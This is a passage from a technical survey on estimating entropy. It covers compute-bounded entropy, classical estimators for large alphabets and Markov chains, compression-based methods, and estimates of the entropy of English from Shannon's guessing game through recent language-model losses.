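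Finzi and colleagues note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand. Yet almost all long strings are far more complex than that, since fewer than one in $2^c$ strings of $n$ bits has a complexity of $n - c$ or less. If someone flips a fair coin a million times, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity of 999,980 bits or less is under one in a million. But no one can prove that that particular string has a complexity above a few thousand bits. The entropy of the source is exactly a million bits, but calculating it requires knowing that the coin is fair, which no one can prove by examining the string.

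### Entropy relative to a computation limit

Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the information in data relative to what an observer can compute. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data, and draw samples from those probabilities, within that limit. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises

$$|P| + \text{expected value of } \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)},$$

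where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The expected loss of $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, which measures what still looks random within the limit. The length of $P^*$ is what they call epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, and it measures the structure that the observer can learn.

Limiting compute changes the question from how much uncertainty remains for the best possible predictor to how much remains for the best predictor within that budget. A developer planning a training run may care more about the second, but the answer applies only to that budget. Finzi and colleagues estimated that, at a limit of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, was random. Some of that information might be predictable with more compute.

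The definition resembles the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of Xu and colleagues, the lowest expected loss within a permitted family of predictors. Finzi and colleagues object that a limit on computation in $\mathcal{V}$-entropy applies only to running a predictor, not to finding it. In their own estimates, the total computation for training and running the predictor must stay within $T$. They train networks of several sizes on different amounts of data and choose the combination with the shortest total description.

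Limiting the length of programs weakens the statistical obstacle. There are at most $2^s$ self-delimiting programs of up to $s$ bits, so the sampling guarantee from the previous section can be extended to all of them at once. With a billion independent documents, a maximum loss of 15 nats per token and $s$ equal to one million, the 95% margin is about 0.28 nats per token. In principle, the sample would give a lower bound on the loss of every program in the class. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the margin would be about 100 nats per token, which is larger than the maximum loss and makes the bound useless.

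Even for the million-bit programs, finding the lowest loss would mean comparing up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Training a network tests only a tiny fraction of them and may miss a much better one. For example, if the data were one long stream from a pseudorandom generator, a short program with the seed built in would predict it perfectly and run quickly, but no feasible training method would find that program. Estimates of the lowest loss achievable within a budget are therefore also upper bounds.

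Results at a small compute budget can also fail to predict results at a larger one. Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting many steps of rule 54: predicting the final row directly and working through the intermediate rows. Working through the rows did worse at low compute. Past a certain compute threshold, it became the better method, and the length of the shortest total description the researchers had found dropped abruptly.

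### Assumptions that restore a lower bound

Lower bounds become possible under assumptions that rule out the lists, tables and hidden seeds used in these arguments. The most direct assumption is that the generating process is known. If we know that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and that the flips are independent, we can calculate its entropy without any data. Knowing only that the process is simple is not enough, as pseudorandom generators show.

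Repeated independent draws from one context also help, because a table with one outcome per context would give the same outcome every time. If the draws differ, at least some of the uncertainty remains even when the context is known.

For continuous outcomes, Pichler and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming a known, bounded range and a known limit on how steeply the density can change. Dropping either assumption makes the guarantee impossible again, and they warn that such regularity assumptions "are not subject to empirical test". Their estimator counts how many samples fall in each cell of a grid, and the guarantee is useful only when samples greatly outnumber cells. With ten measurements per case and ten intervals for each measurement, the grid has ten billion cells.

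Entropy can be bounded from below when the alphabet is small, because there is no long tail of rare items to replace. The sample can even be somewhat smaller than the number of possible symbols. This works for single characters or bytes, but whole documents are far too varied. A lower bound on the entropy of the next byte given its context also requires short memory, meaning that only the last few symbols affect the next one. The relevant contexts then recur often. There are about 17 million possible three-byte contexts, and a large collection of text contains the common ones many times. There are about $10^{24}$ possible ten-byte contexts, and most long contexts in real text are too rare to provide useful counts. Language models continue to benefit from context well beyond the last ten bytes, so text has a longer memory than that.

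## How well do classical entropy estimators work on large alphabets and long memory?

Statisticians have long estimated entropy from samples without training a language model. An accurate estimate would be enough to judge a predictor, even though it is not a guaranteed lower bound, which the previous section showed to be impossible without assumptions. The estimates are accurate when the source has few symbols and a short memory, but on text they can be wrong by several bits per word.

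### The plug-in estimator and its bias

The simplest estimator counts how often each symbol occurs in a sample of $n$ independent draws and computes the entropy of the observed frequencies $\hat p$, as if they were the true probabilities $p$. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, for the same reason that training loss can fall below the irreducible loss. It equals the log loss of the predictions $\hat p$ on the sample they came from, and no other fixed probabilities have a lower loss on that sample. In symbols,

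$$H(\hat p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(x_j) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p).$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the true probabilities, and its expected value is the entropy. The KL divergence is never negative, so the plug-in estimate is too low on average, by the expected divergence. For an alphabet of $S$ symbols and a large sample, $2n$ times the divergence is approximately chi-squared with $S-1$ degrees of freedom and therefore has a mean of about $S-1$. The average shortfall is then about $(S-1)/(2n)$ nats. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount to the estimate, replacing $S$ with the number of distinct symbols in the sample when $S$ is unknown.

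For 10,000 draws from 100 equally likely symbols, the true entropy is 4.605 nats and the shortfall is 0.005. The correction removes nearly all of it. Wu and Yang (2014) give the expansion's next term in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, and here that term is less than 0.00001.

With a million equally likely symbols and still 10,000 draws, the true entropy is 13.82 nats. A sample of $n$ draws contains at most $n$ distinct symbols, so the plug-in estimate can't exceed $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21. About 9,950 distinct symbols will appear, so the Miller–Madow correction adds 0.50 and gives 9.70, which is still 4.1 nats too low. Using the true alphabet size $S$ in the correction is worse, because it adds 50 nats. The formula assumes that $n$ is much larger than $S$.

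### Better estimators

More sophisticated estimators use the pattern of repeats to infer something about unseen symbols. Grassberger's estimator starts from the plug-in formula, $\ln n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i N_i \ln N_i$, where $N_i$ is the count of symbol $i$, and replaces $\ln N_i$ with a function that reduces the bias. At a count of one, where $\ln N_i$ is zero, this function is −1.27, so each symbol seen only once raises the estimate. In the million-symbol example, the result is about 10.5 nats.

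Chao and Shen's estimator starts with the share of draws whose symbol occurs only once. Good and Turing argued that this share estimates the total probability of unseen symbols. In the example the share is 99%, so the estimator scales down the observed frequencies until they sum to 1%. It then gives more weight to symbols that were unlikely to appear, since each represents many others that did not appear. The resulting estimate is 13.82 nats, with a standard error of about 0.14.

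This success depends on the unseen symbols resembling the seen ones. Suppose 1% of draws came instead from a separate set of $10^{100}$ equally likely symbols. The true entropy would rise by 2.2 nats, but the sample would hardly change, because those hundred draws would be singletons, as nearly all the others already are.

Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek use a Bayesian estimator that averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible given the sample. On a large alphabet, the usual Dirichlet priors almost fix the entropy before any data arrive, so the estimator mixes many of these priors to make the combined prior roughly flat over the possible values of the entropy.

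Wu and Yang instead use polynomials. With $n$ draws, only polynomials of degree at most $n$ in the probabilities have unbiased estimators, and entropy is not a polynomial. The difficulty is greatest for probabilities near zero, where the curve $-p\ln p$ becomes infinitely steep. For rare symbols, they replace the curve with its best-fitting polynomial and estimate that without bias. Common symbols need only the plug-in estimator with a small correction. A higher degree fits the curve better but makes the estimate noisier, so the degree has to balance the two errors.

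Up to constant factors, the worst-case mean squared error of the best possible estimator is

$$\left(\frac{S}{n \ln S}\right)^2 + \frac{(\ln S)^2}{n},$$

provided that $n$ is at least a constant times $S/\ln S$. With fewer draws, no estimator is reliably accurate for every source. The first term is the squared bias. For the plug-in it is $(S/n)^2$, so the plug-in needs many more than $S$ draws. Wu and Yang credit Gregory and Paul Valiant with finding the $S/\ln S$ threshold. To prove their lower bound, they construct two families of sources whose symbol probabilities match in their first several moments. Samples from the two families look alike although the entropies differ.

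Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) reached the same threshold independently in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*. They describe the gain as a larger effective sample, because their estimator does about as well with $n$ draws as the plug-in does with $n \ln n$. For an alphabet of a million symbols, this reduces the data needed by a factor of about 14. The estimator would still need far too much data to work on whole documents, since there are about $10^{4699}$ possible strings of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

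### Dependent data

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. A chain with $S$ symbols has $S(S-1)$ free probabilities, so we might expect $S^2$ to replace $S$ in the required sample sizes. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2018) confirm this in *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space*. For each symbol, their method applies one of the improved estimators to all the symbols that followed it in the data. It then averages the results, weighting each symbol by how often it occurred. This method needs many more than $S^2/\ln S$ observations, while the plug-in needs many more than $S^2$, even if the symbols are independent. With 1,000 independent, equally likely symbols and 100,000 observations, the plug-in estimate is on average at least 2.3 nats below the true entropy rate of 6.9 nats.

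These results also require the chain to mix fast enough, meaning that the influence of its starting state must fade quickly. A chain might produce nearly random symbols in one region and nearly predictable ones in another, and change region about once in a billion steps. A million observations would then probably all come from one region and give no information about the other. Slow mixing can greatly increase the plug-in's variance. Han and colleagues show that it does not affect the bias, which vanishes for every chain once $n$ is much larger than $S^2$. Their guarantee covers chains whose relaxation time, a measure of how long the starting state's influence lasts, is at most about $S/(\ln S)^3$ steps.

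The guarantee also assumes that the chain is reversible, meaning that each pair of neighbouring symbols is equally common in either order. English is not reversible, since "of the" is far more common than "the of". A context of several words makes the chain much larger, because each sequence of context words becomes a separate state.

### Estimates for two collections of text

Han and colleagues nevertheless applied their method to English to estimate how far language models were from the limit. They used the One Billion Word corpus, which has about 740 million words (2.4 million distinct), and the Penn Treebank, which has 1.2 million words (47,000 distinct). They estimated the entropy of the next word given zero to three preceding words.

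| Words of context | Penn Treebank (bits per word) | One Billion Word (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.62 | 10.85 |
| 1 | 6.68 | 7.52 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 5.52 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.46 |

The best models Han and colleagues knew of had losses of 5.96 bits per word on the Penn Treebank and 4.55 on One Billion Word. More context can only lower the true entropy, so if the three-word estimates were right, the models were at least as far from the limit as their losses were from those estimates. Han and colleagues put this gap at no less than 4.4 bits on the Penn Treebank and 0.89 bits on One Billion Word, though their own figures for One Billion Word give 1.09.

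The Penn Treebank figure mostly reflects the small sample. The two corpora differ by only 0.23 bits without context, but by 0.84 bits with one word of context and about 2 bits with two or three. Both are largely news English, and it is hard to see why the Penn Treebank should be so much more predictable only when the context is longer. Undersampling easily explains the pattern, since longer contexts recur less often and a context that occurs once has only one recorded continuation.

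The plug-in estimate of entropy from $n$ observations never exceeds $\log_2 n$ bits, as Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001) note in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions*. For the Penn Treebank this limit is 20.2 bits, however long the block of words. The entropy of a block is the sum of the conditional entropies of its words, and the first two words in the table already account for 17.3 bits. That leaves at most 2.9 bits in the plug-in estimate for the third and all later words combined, even if the language really had five bits in each. Han and colleagues' estimator can exceed the limit, but its four figures add up to only 22.2 bits.

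They also resampled the corpus and found that the Penn Treebank estimate had a standard deviation of 0.0025 bits. Resampling measures random variation, but it cannot reveal a bias that every resample shares.

The One Billion Word estimate uses far more data but is probably too low as well. To get within 0.1 bits of the final estimate, Han and colleagues needed 0.04% of the corpus with no context, 10% with one word of context and 54% with two. If the two-word estimate was still rising at the full corpus size, doubling the corpus would add roughly another 0.1 bits. They don't report this check for three words of context, where undersampling is worse.

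Models have since improved on both corpora. The deduplication study tested Transformer-XL on the One Billion Word news benchmark, where its perplexity of 21.8 is equivalent to 4.45 bits per word. The sentences in that corpus are in random order, so models gain little from reading beyond the current sentence. On the Penn Treebank, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 in 2020, or 4.36 bits per word. That is much better than 5.96, but still nearly three times the supposed limit of 1.50. These scores are upper bounds on the entropy, so they can't refute the 1.50 estimate, and the case against it is based on the sample size instead.

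Undersampling still affects new work. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated conditional entropies for contexts of up to six symbols, fitted an exponential curve to them and took the curve's limit as the entropy rate. This gave 0.716 bits per word for 11.5 million words of written American English, and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the pooled output of 18 language models. For two of the smaller groups of model output, the fitted entropy rate was negative, which is impossible. Scharringhausen acknowledges the undersampling but discusses it in terms of an alphabet of about 45 characters, so it is unclear whether the figures refer to words.

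### Compression and match lengths

Counting blocks requires choosing a block length in advance, which compression programs avoid. A compressor is universal if its output, in bits per symbol, converges to the entropy rate for every source in a broad class, without prior information about the source. Lempel–Ziv compressors achieve this by searching for earlier copies of the upcoming text.

The lengths of these copies can provide an entropy estimate without any compression. In a source with an entropy rate of $H$ bits per symbol, a typical string of length $L$ has a probability of about $2^{-LH}$, so it recurs about once every $2^{LH}$ symbols. The longest match in the previous $n$ symbols should therefore have a length of about $L = (\log_2 n)/H$. Solving for $H$ gives the estimate $(\log_2 n)/L$. If the matches in a window of a million symbols average 40 symbols, the estimate is $19.9/40$,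 or 0.50 bits per symbol.

*Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) proves that two versions of this estimator converge to the entropy rate for every stationary, ergodic source with a finite alphabet. A source is ergodic if averages over one long sequence approach its true averages. But the bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of symbols observed, so halving the bias requires squaring $n$, for example from a million to a trillion.

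Context-tree weighting converges much faster on sources with limited memory. It considers every model in which the next symbol depends on a variable number of preceding symbols, up to some maximum, and averages their predictions using Bayes' rule. An efficient algorithm computes this average exactly, in time proportional to the length of the data. The estimate is the average log loss of these predictions, each made before seeing the symbol in question. Its expected value is therefore never below the entropy rate. If the true source is a model of this kind with $m$ distinct contexts, the estimate exceeds the entropy rate on average by at most

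$$\frac{m}{2n}\log_2 n$$

bits per symbol, plus a term of order $1/n$. For 1,000 contexts and a million binary symbols, this is 0.01 bits. For 100,000 contexts it is a full bit, which is the most entropy that a binary symbol can have, so the guarantee is then empty.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated binary sequences of a million symbols. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the true entropy rate. The ranges cover two match-length estimators.

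| Source | Plug-in, blocks of 20 | Match lengths | Context-tree weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | 0.5 | 10.0–14.5 | 0.5 |
| Markov chain, memory of 10 symbols | 10.0 | 2.7–6.2 | 0.8 |
| Hidden Markov model, 3 states | 4.4 | 11.8–43.5 | 3.5 |

The plug-in estimate was too high on the chain with a memory of ten symbols. Dividing the entropy of a block by its length overstates the entropy rate, because the first symbols of each block have little context. Undersampling lowers the estimate. Nobody can tell from the estimate alone which error is larger, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy rate. The match-length estimates were also too high in some cases and too low in others.

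*Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) extends the Bayesian approach by drawing many models from the posterior distribution and calculating the entropy rate of each, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. This method assumes that one of the models considered is correct. If the source has a longer memory than any of them, the range can be narrow and still miss the true entropy rate.

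### Why no convergence rate holds for every source

We can know that an estimator converges without knowing how much data it needs. Antos and Kontoyiannis prove that, for independent draws from an infinite alphabet, the plug-in estimator converges to the entropy whatever the source, but no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any sequence of error targets that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a source with finite entropy on which the estimator's expected error exceeds the target by arbitrarily large factors at infinitely many sample sizes.

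Their proof, like Pichler and colleagues' for continuous outcomes, puts entropy where a sample will probably miss it. The source has infinitely many rare groups of symbols, and each group's probability either belongs to a single symbol or is spread evenly over an enormous number of them. For example, a group with a probability of one in a billion adds about 0.001 bits to the entropy if it contains $2^{976{,}563}$ equally likely symbols, but a sample of a million draws has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The proof makes the groups rare enough that the error exceeds any chosen target at infinitely many sample sizes.

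Assumptions about rare symbols make it possible to guarantee a convergence rate, but that rate can be very slow. Antos and Kontoyiannis show that if the $i$-th most common symbol has probability proportional to $1/i^q$, with $q$ between 1 and 2, the plug-in estimator's error shrinks like $n^{-(q-1)/q}$. Word frequencies in English roughly follow such a law with $q$ close to 1. At $q = 1.1$, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

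The problem remains with a finite alphabet if the source has memory. A code's redundancy is the number of bits it uses beyond the entropy. Every code corresponds to a predictor, and redundancy per symbol is that predictor's excess loss. B-processes are sources made by applying a fixed rule to a stream of independent draws, and they include many Markov chains. *Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* proves that for any sequence of codes and any function $\rho(n)$ that grows more slowly than $n$, some B-process has an expected redundancy of at least $\rho(n)$ at infinitely many lengths $n$. One such function is $n/\ln\ln n$, which is still 0.3 bits per symbol at a trillion symbols.

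## What do the estimates of the entropy of English show?

Researchers have been estimating the entropy of printed English for more than seventy years. Their estimates range from 1.75 bits per character to about half a bit, and one conjecture puts the limit at zero.

### Shannon's guessing game

The first estimates came from counting letter sequences. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, and estimated the entropy of the next character as 4.03 bits with no context, 3.32 given the preceding character and about 3.1 given the preceding two. Nobody had frequency tables for longer sequences, so Shannon turned to people, who know a great deal about the statistics of their language without counting.

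A subject sees the text so far and guesses the next character until the guess is right. The experimenter records only the number of guesses for each character. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 of them correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight. An imaginary identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from these numbers, so the numbers have the same entropy as the text.

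Let $q_i$ be the share of characters that the subject gets on guess $i$. Treating the numbers as independent of one another can only overstate their entropy, so the entropy $F$ of the next character satisfies

$$F \le -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

This upper bound is the loss of a crude predictor that gives probability $q_1$ to the subject's first guess, $q_2$ to the second, and so on, however sure the subject feels. The bound holds whether the subject guesses well or badly, apart from sampling error.

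The lower bound requires an ideal guesser, who always names characters in order of their true probability. In any given context, sort those probabilities from largest to smallest and picture them as a descending staircase. The staircase can be cut into flat layers, where layer $i$ covers the $i$ most likely characters equally. Drawing a character is then the same as drawing a layer and picking one of its $i$ characters at random. Knowing the layer can only reduce the uncertainty on average, and $\log_2 i$ bits still remain. Averaging over contexts gives

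$$F \ge \sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i.$$

In Shannon's example, the rank frequencies are 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and four of 0.025. Cutting them into layers of width one, two, four and eight gives the layers probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The lower bound is $0.30 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 3 = 1.1$ bits, and the upper bound is 1.87 bits. The ranks can't narrow this range, because they don't show whether the subject was certain in some places and lost in others, or moderately sure throughout.

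Shannon's main experiment used passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A hundred characters is a small sample, and the upper bound rose from 2.2 with five known letters to 2.8 with six, then fell to 1.8 with seven, even though more context can never raise the bound for an ideal guesser.

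The lower bound has a worse problem, because people are not ideal guessers. Suppose a hidden rule fully determines a sequence of ones and zeros, and a guesser who doesn't know the rule is right 80% of the time. The formula gives a "lower bound" of 0.4 bits, but the true entropy is zero. Shannon knew about this gap in the proof. His rough calculations suggested that an ideal guesser's bound would fall far enough below the true entropy to more than offset human error, because real letter probabilities are far from uniform. But any such calculation has to assume how far people fall short of ideal guessing, which is unknown.

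Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that Thomas Cover and Roger King called Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits a "lower bound to an upper bound". Language models have since gone below that figure on other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the August 2026 web sample is 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte. This doesn't refute Shannon's figure for Malone's biography, but it means 0.6 bits can't be a floor for English in general.

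### Bets, word counts and compression

A rank reveals which character the subject thinks most likely but not how likely. Cover and King fixed this in 1978 by having people bet. At each step a subject divides all of their current capital among the 27 characters, and the stake on the correct one pays 27 to 1. A subject who puts a fraction $b$ on the correct character multiplies their capital by $27b$. If a starting capital of 1 has become $S_n$ after $n$ characters, then

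$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

is the average log loss of the bets, treated as probabilities. The method turns a person into a predictor with a measured held-out loss, which is an upper bound on the entropy in the usual way.

Cover and King's subjects read 1,490 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian* and bet on the next 75. Individual subjects scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and a weighted average of all their bets scored 1.25. A gambler with that loss would have multiplied their capital by about $10^{79}$. In *Information Theory*, Tune (2013) quotes 1.34 bits for the same book. The difference from 1.25 hardly matters with a sample this short. If the loss on single characters had a standard deviation of 2 bits, the standard error over 75 characters would be 0.23 bits even if the losses were independent.

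Computers made much larger samples possible. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 583 million words. They tested it on the 5.96 million characters of the Brown Corpus, which samples 500 documents published in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character. Word choice accounted for 1.61 bits, and the spelling of unknown words, capital letters and spacing accounted for the rest. Brown and colleagues insisted that the model be built without any knowledge of the test text. Even restricting its alphabet to the characters found in the corpus would have lowered the loss and invalidated the bound.

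Brown et al. (1992) called the trigram idea "almost moronic" linguistically and hoped that others would produce steadily decreasing upper bounds. Their bound was higher than the estimates from human subjects, but the two can't be compared directly because theirs came from a vastly larger sample and a different text.

To make the comparison fair, Teahan and Cleary scanned all six volumes of Malone's biography of Jefferson, reduced the text to a 27-character alphabet and tested a compression program on the last chapter of the first volume. The program predicts each character from the few before it, using counts of what followed them earlier in the text. It needed 2.40 bits per character without training and 1.60 after training on the rest of the six volumes. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols reduced this to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training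 text reduced it to 1.46.

The chapter was easier than the passage Cover and King had used, so that score makes the program look closer to human performance than it was. On that short passage, the trained program scored 1.73, against 1.25 for the pooled human bets, which means people were still much better predictors.

| Year | Predictor | Text scored | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | One person's guesses (Shannon) | *Jefferson the Virginian*, 100 characters | 1.3 |
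| 1978 | Pooled human bets (Cover and King) | *Jefferson the Virginian*, 75 characters | 1.25 |
| 1992 | Trigram model (Brown and colleagues) | Brown Corpus, 5.96 million characters | 1.75 |
| 1996 | Trained compressor (Teahan and Cleary) | *Jefferson the Virginian*, last chapter, 46,137 characters | 1.46 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | August 2026 web pages, roughly 430,000 bytes | 0.48 |

For machine predictors, the bound on entropy fell as the models improved and used more context, which grew from two words for the trigram model to as many as a thousand tokens for DeepSeek.

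Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016) tried to estimate the entropy rate itself by compressing large collections of text and extrapolating the compressed size per character to an unlimited amount of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that the fall in compressed size in such estimates is partly due to the compressor's own learning, because a universal compressor starts with no knowledge of the language and learns it as it reads. Teahan and Cleary's drop from 2.40 to 1.60 bits shows how large that effect can be. The extrapolated limit also depends on the formula chosen for the curve, as do the constants researchers fit to losses at different model sizes.

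### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon thought that the entropy of the next character levelled off once about 100 preceding characters were known. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a curve that never levels off, with entropy falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ when $N$ preceding characters are known. If that pattern holds for any length of context, the entropy rate of English is zero. In Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for the benefit of context, entropy also falls as a power of context length, but toward an entropy rate that may be above zero.

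Even if the entropy rate of English were zero, each new character in a finite text would still carry some information. The total would keep growing, in proportion to the square root of the text's length under Hilberg's proposal. But the rate of fall he proposed is hard to believe. If the entropy is 1 bit per character after 100 characters, it would be 0.1 bits after 10,000, and a novel of a million characters would contain about 20,000 bits. An ideal predictor could then compress the novel to 2,500 bytes, about the size of one page of uncompressed text.

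A slower fall toward zero is much harder to rule out. Suppose the measured entropy is 1.00 bits at 100 characters, 0.80 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 10,000. A power law that falls toward a limit of 0.33 fits these numbers exactly, while one that falls toward zero predicts 0.64 at the last point instead of 0.66. An error of 0.02 bits in that one measurement would hide whether the limit is 0.33 bits or zero.

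Scheibner and colleagues used language models to extend the curve far beyond Shannon's 100 characters. They tested OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news, stories and poetry. For each context length, they averaged each model's loss on the next token, then converted tokens to characters.

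On C4, the web collection, the loss at 100 characters was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters with no sign of a plateau, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The loss fell much more slowly than an extrapolation from short contexts would suggest, so the curve does not support Hilberg's particular exponent. The curve is compatible with either a slow decline to zero or a plateau at some lower level.

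Factors other than longer context may explain part of the decline in loss. Scheibner and colleagues scored the early tokens of each document with short contexts and the late tokens with long ones, so context length and position in the document rose together. If long web pages end with more predictable text than they begin with, such as repeated menus or legal notices, the loss would fall even for a model that ignored distant text. Memorisation may also contribute, because their own model was trained on a filtered part of C4 and a longer excerpt makes a known document easier to recognise.

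They also computed the mutual information between characters $d$ positions apart by counting how often each pair occurred, which requires no model. In C4 it was small but still detectable at separations of thousands of characters, and it fell roughly as $d^{-0.12}$. Distant characters therefore carry information about each other, but the distant text may add nothing once the nearer text is known. For example, if an article's topic influences its choice of words throughout, characters at the beginning and end will be correlated, but the last page alone may reveal the topic. The falling loss is more direct evidence that distant text helps, subject to the doubts about position.

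Poetry differed from web text and Wikipedia in that its loss was higher and seemed to reach a real plateau. But a flat loss curve shows only that this model got no further benefit from context. The poetry contexts ended at about 8,000 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear whether differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. In their own training run, the loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long contexts kept falling slowly. A plateau at long contexts could therefore mean that the model hasn't finished learning to use them.

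They also compared each model's loss with the entropy of its own predictions, which is the loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. For three of the four models, the two averages agreed closely at long contexts. This agreement could mean that the models have reached the true distribution, but Scheibner and colleagues warn that this is "not the only explanation". The predictor from the opening example, which always gives "one" a probability of 0.7, shows the same agreement even when all of its loss is excess.

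### Repeated sequences

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) studies long texts by counting how often blocks of $m$ characters recur within a book. If each block $w$ has probability $p_w$, two randomly chosen positions start the same block with probability $\sum_w p_w^2$. The Rényi entropy of order 2 is minus the base-2 logarithm of this sum, and it gives more weight to common blocks than ordinary entropy does.

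In 400 books from Project Gutenberg, most of them between 30,000 and 600,000 characters long, this entropy grew more and more slowly as the block length $m$ increased. A power of $m$ fit the growth better in the shorter books, and a power of $\log m$ often fit better in the longer ones. Either curve would imply an entropy rate of zero if it continued forever. But a positive entropy rate would add a term proportional to $m$, which Tanaka-Ishii left out of both fits because blocks of this length are too short to separate it from the rest of the growth. Tanaka-Ishii says that whether the entropy rate of language is positive remains open.

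The order-2 entropy can also stop growing when the ordinary entropy does not. Suppose that at every length, 1% of blocks are identical and the rest are random. Two blocks chosen at random then match with probability at least one in 10,000, so the order-2 entropy cannot exceed 13.3 bits, while the ordinary entropy rises without limit. A few stock phrases could similarly flatten the measured curve.

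Tanaka-Ishii ran the same analysis on stories generated by four GPT models. The fitted exponents rose with model size, and GPT-5's were clearly higher than those for human books of the same length. A model that had exactly learned the distribution of novels would generate text with the same pattern of repeats as real novels. But these chat models were following a prompt and weren't trained to imitate a random book from Project Gutenberg, so the difference can't be converted into an amount of excess loss.

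### An entropy rate from a theory of meaning

Every upper bound so far comes from a predictor's loss. An estimate derived from a theory of how texts are built wouldn't depend on how well any predictor performs. If it were close to the best model's loss, and there were good reason to trust the theory, it would be evidence that little of that loss is excess.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, propose such an estimate. They picture a text as a tree in which the whole text divides into at most $K$ chunks, each with its own main point, and each chunk divides again until single words or short phrases are left. Their mathematical model of these trees splits a chunk of $n$ tokens by placing $K-1$ dividers at random, with every arrangement equally likely. Some pieces may be empty, so a chunk stays whole if its dividers all fall at its ends.

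With $K=2$ and three tokens, the possible splits are 3+0, 0+3, 2+1 and 1+2, each with probability one quarter. In the last two cases, the two-token piece can split in three ways. The entropy of the tree is therefore $\ln 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 = 1.94$ nats. For long texts, the entropy grows in proportion to length, at a rate $h_K$ that depends only on $K$. For $K=4$, this rate is about 2.5 nats per token.

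Zhong and colleagues then had language models divide 925 Reddit stories into meaningful chunks and compared the chunk sizes with the theory. On a random subset of 50 stories, $K=4$ fitted best. Llama-3.3-70B's loss on the full set was 2.56 nats per token, close to 2.5. Across genres, model losses rose with the best-fitting $K$, which was 2 for machine-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones and 6 for modern poetry.

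The match is less informative than it looks. $K$ must be a whole number, and the formula gives about 1.1 nats for $K=2$, so each step from $K=2$ to $K=4$ adds 0.7 nats on average. With steps that large, agreement to within 0.06 nats is partly luck.

There is also a problem with what the number measures. The tree records where a text divides and says nothing about which words it contains. If the text determines its tree, then

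$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{tree}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{tree}).$$

The real trees must have much less entropy than the random ones. The model's loss limits the entropy of the text to about 2.56 nats per token. If the real trees had an entropy of 2.5, the choice of words would add at most 0.06, and someone who knew only the positions of the cuts could reconstruct nearly the whole story. They couldn't, because changing a character's name or the colour of a coat doesn't change the tree. The real trees can have less entropy even if their chunk sizes match those of the random trees at each level, because grammar and meaning make the positions of the cuts more predictable.

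Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't model word choice, syntax or knowledge of the world, and that small chunks may deviate from it in ways that affect the entropy rate. They also note that they used language models to build the trees, so the structure may partly reflect those models. Their results suggest that texts with more complicated structure are harder to predict, but don't supply the missing lower bound.

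*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) studies texts generated by randomly chosen grammars and explains why entropy falls slowly as context length increases. But these grammars can generate anything from almost pure noise to almost completely predictable text, depending on their settings. Determining where English lies in that range requires measurements of real text, so the theory can't provide an independent check on those measurements.

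### English is not one source

All of these estimates treat English as having a single entropy. Teahan and Cleary quote Cover and King as saying that "English is generated by many sources, and each source has its own characteristic entropy". Shannon had already noticed that his subjects were worse at predicting newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than ordinary literary prose.

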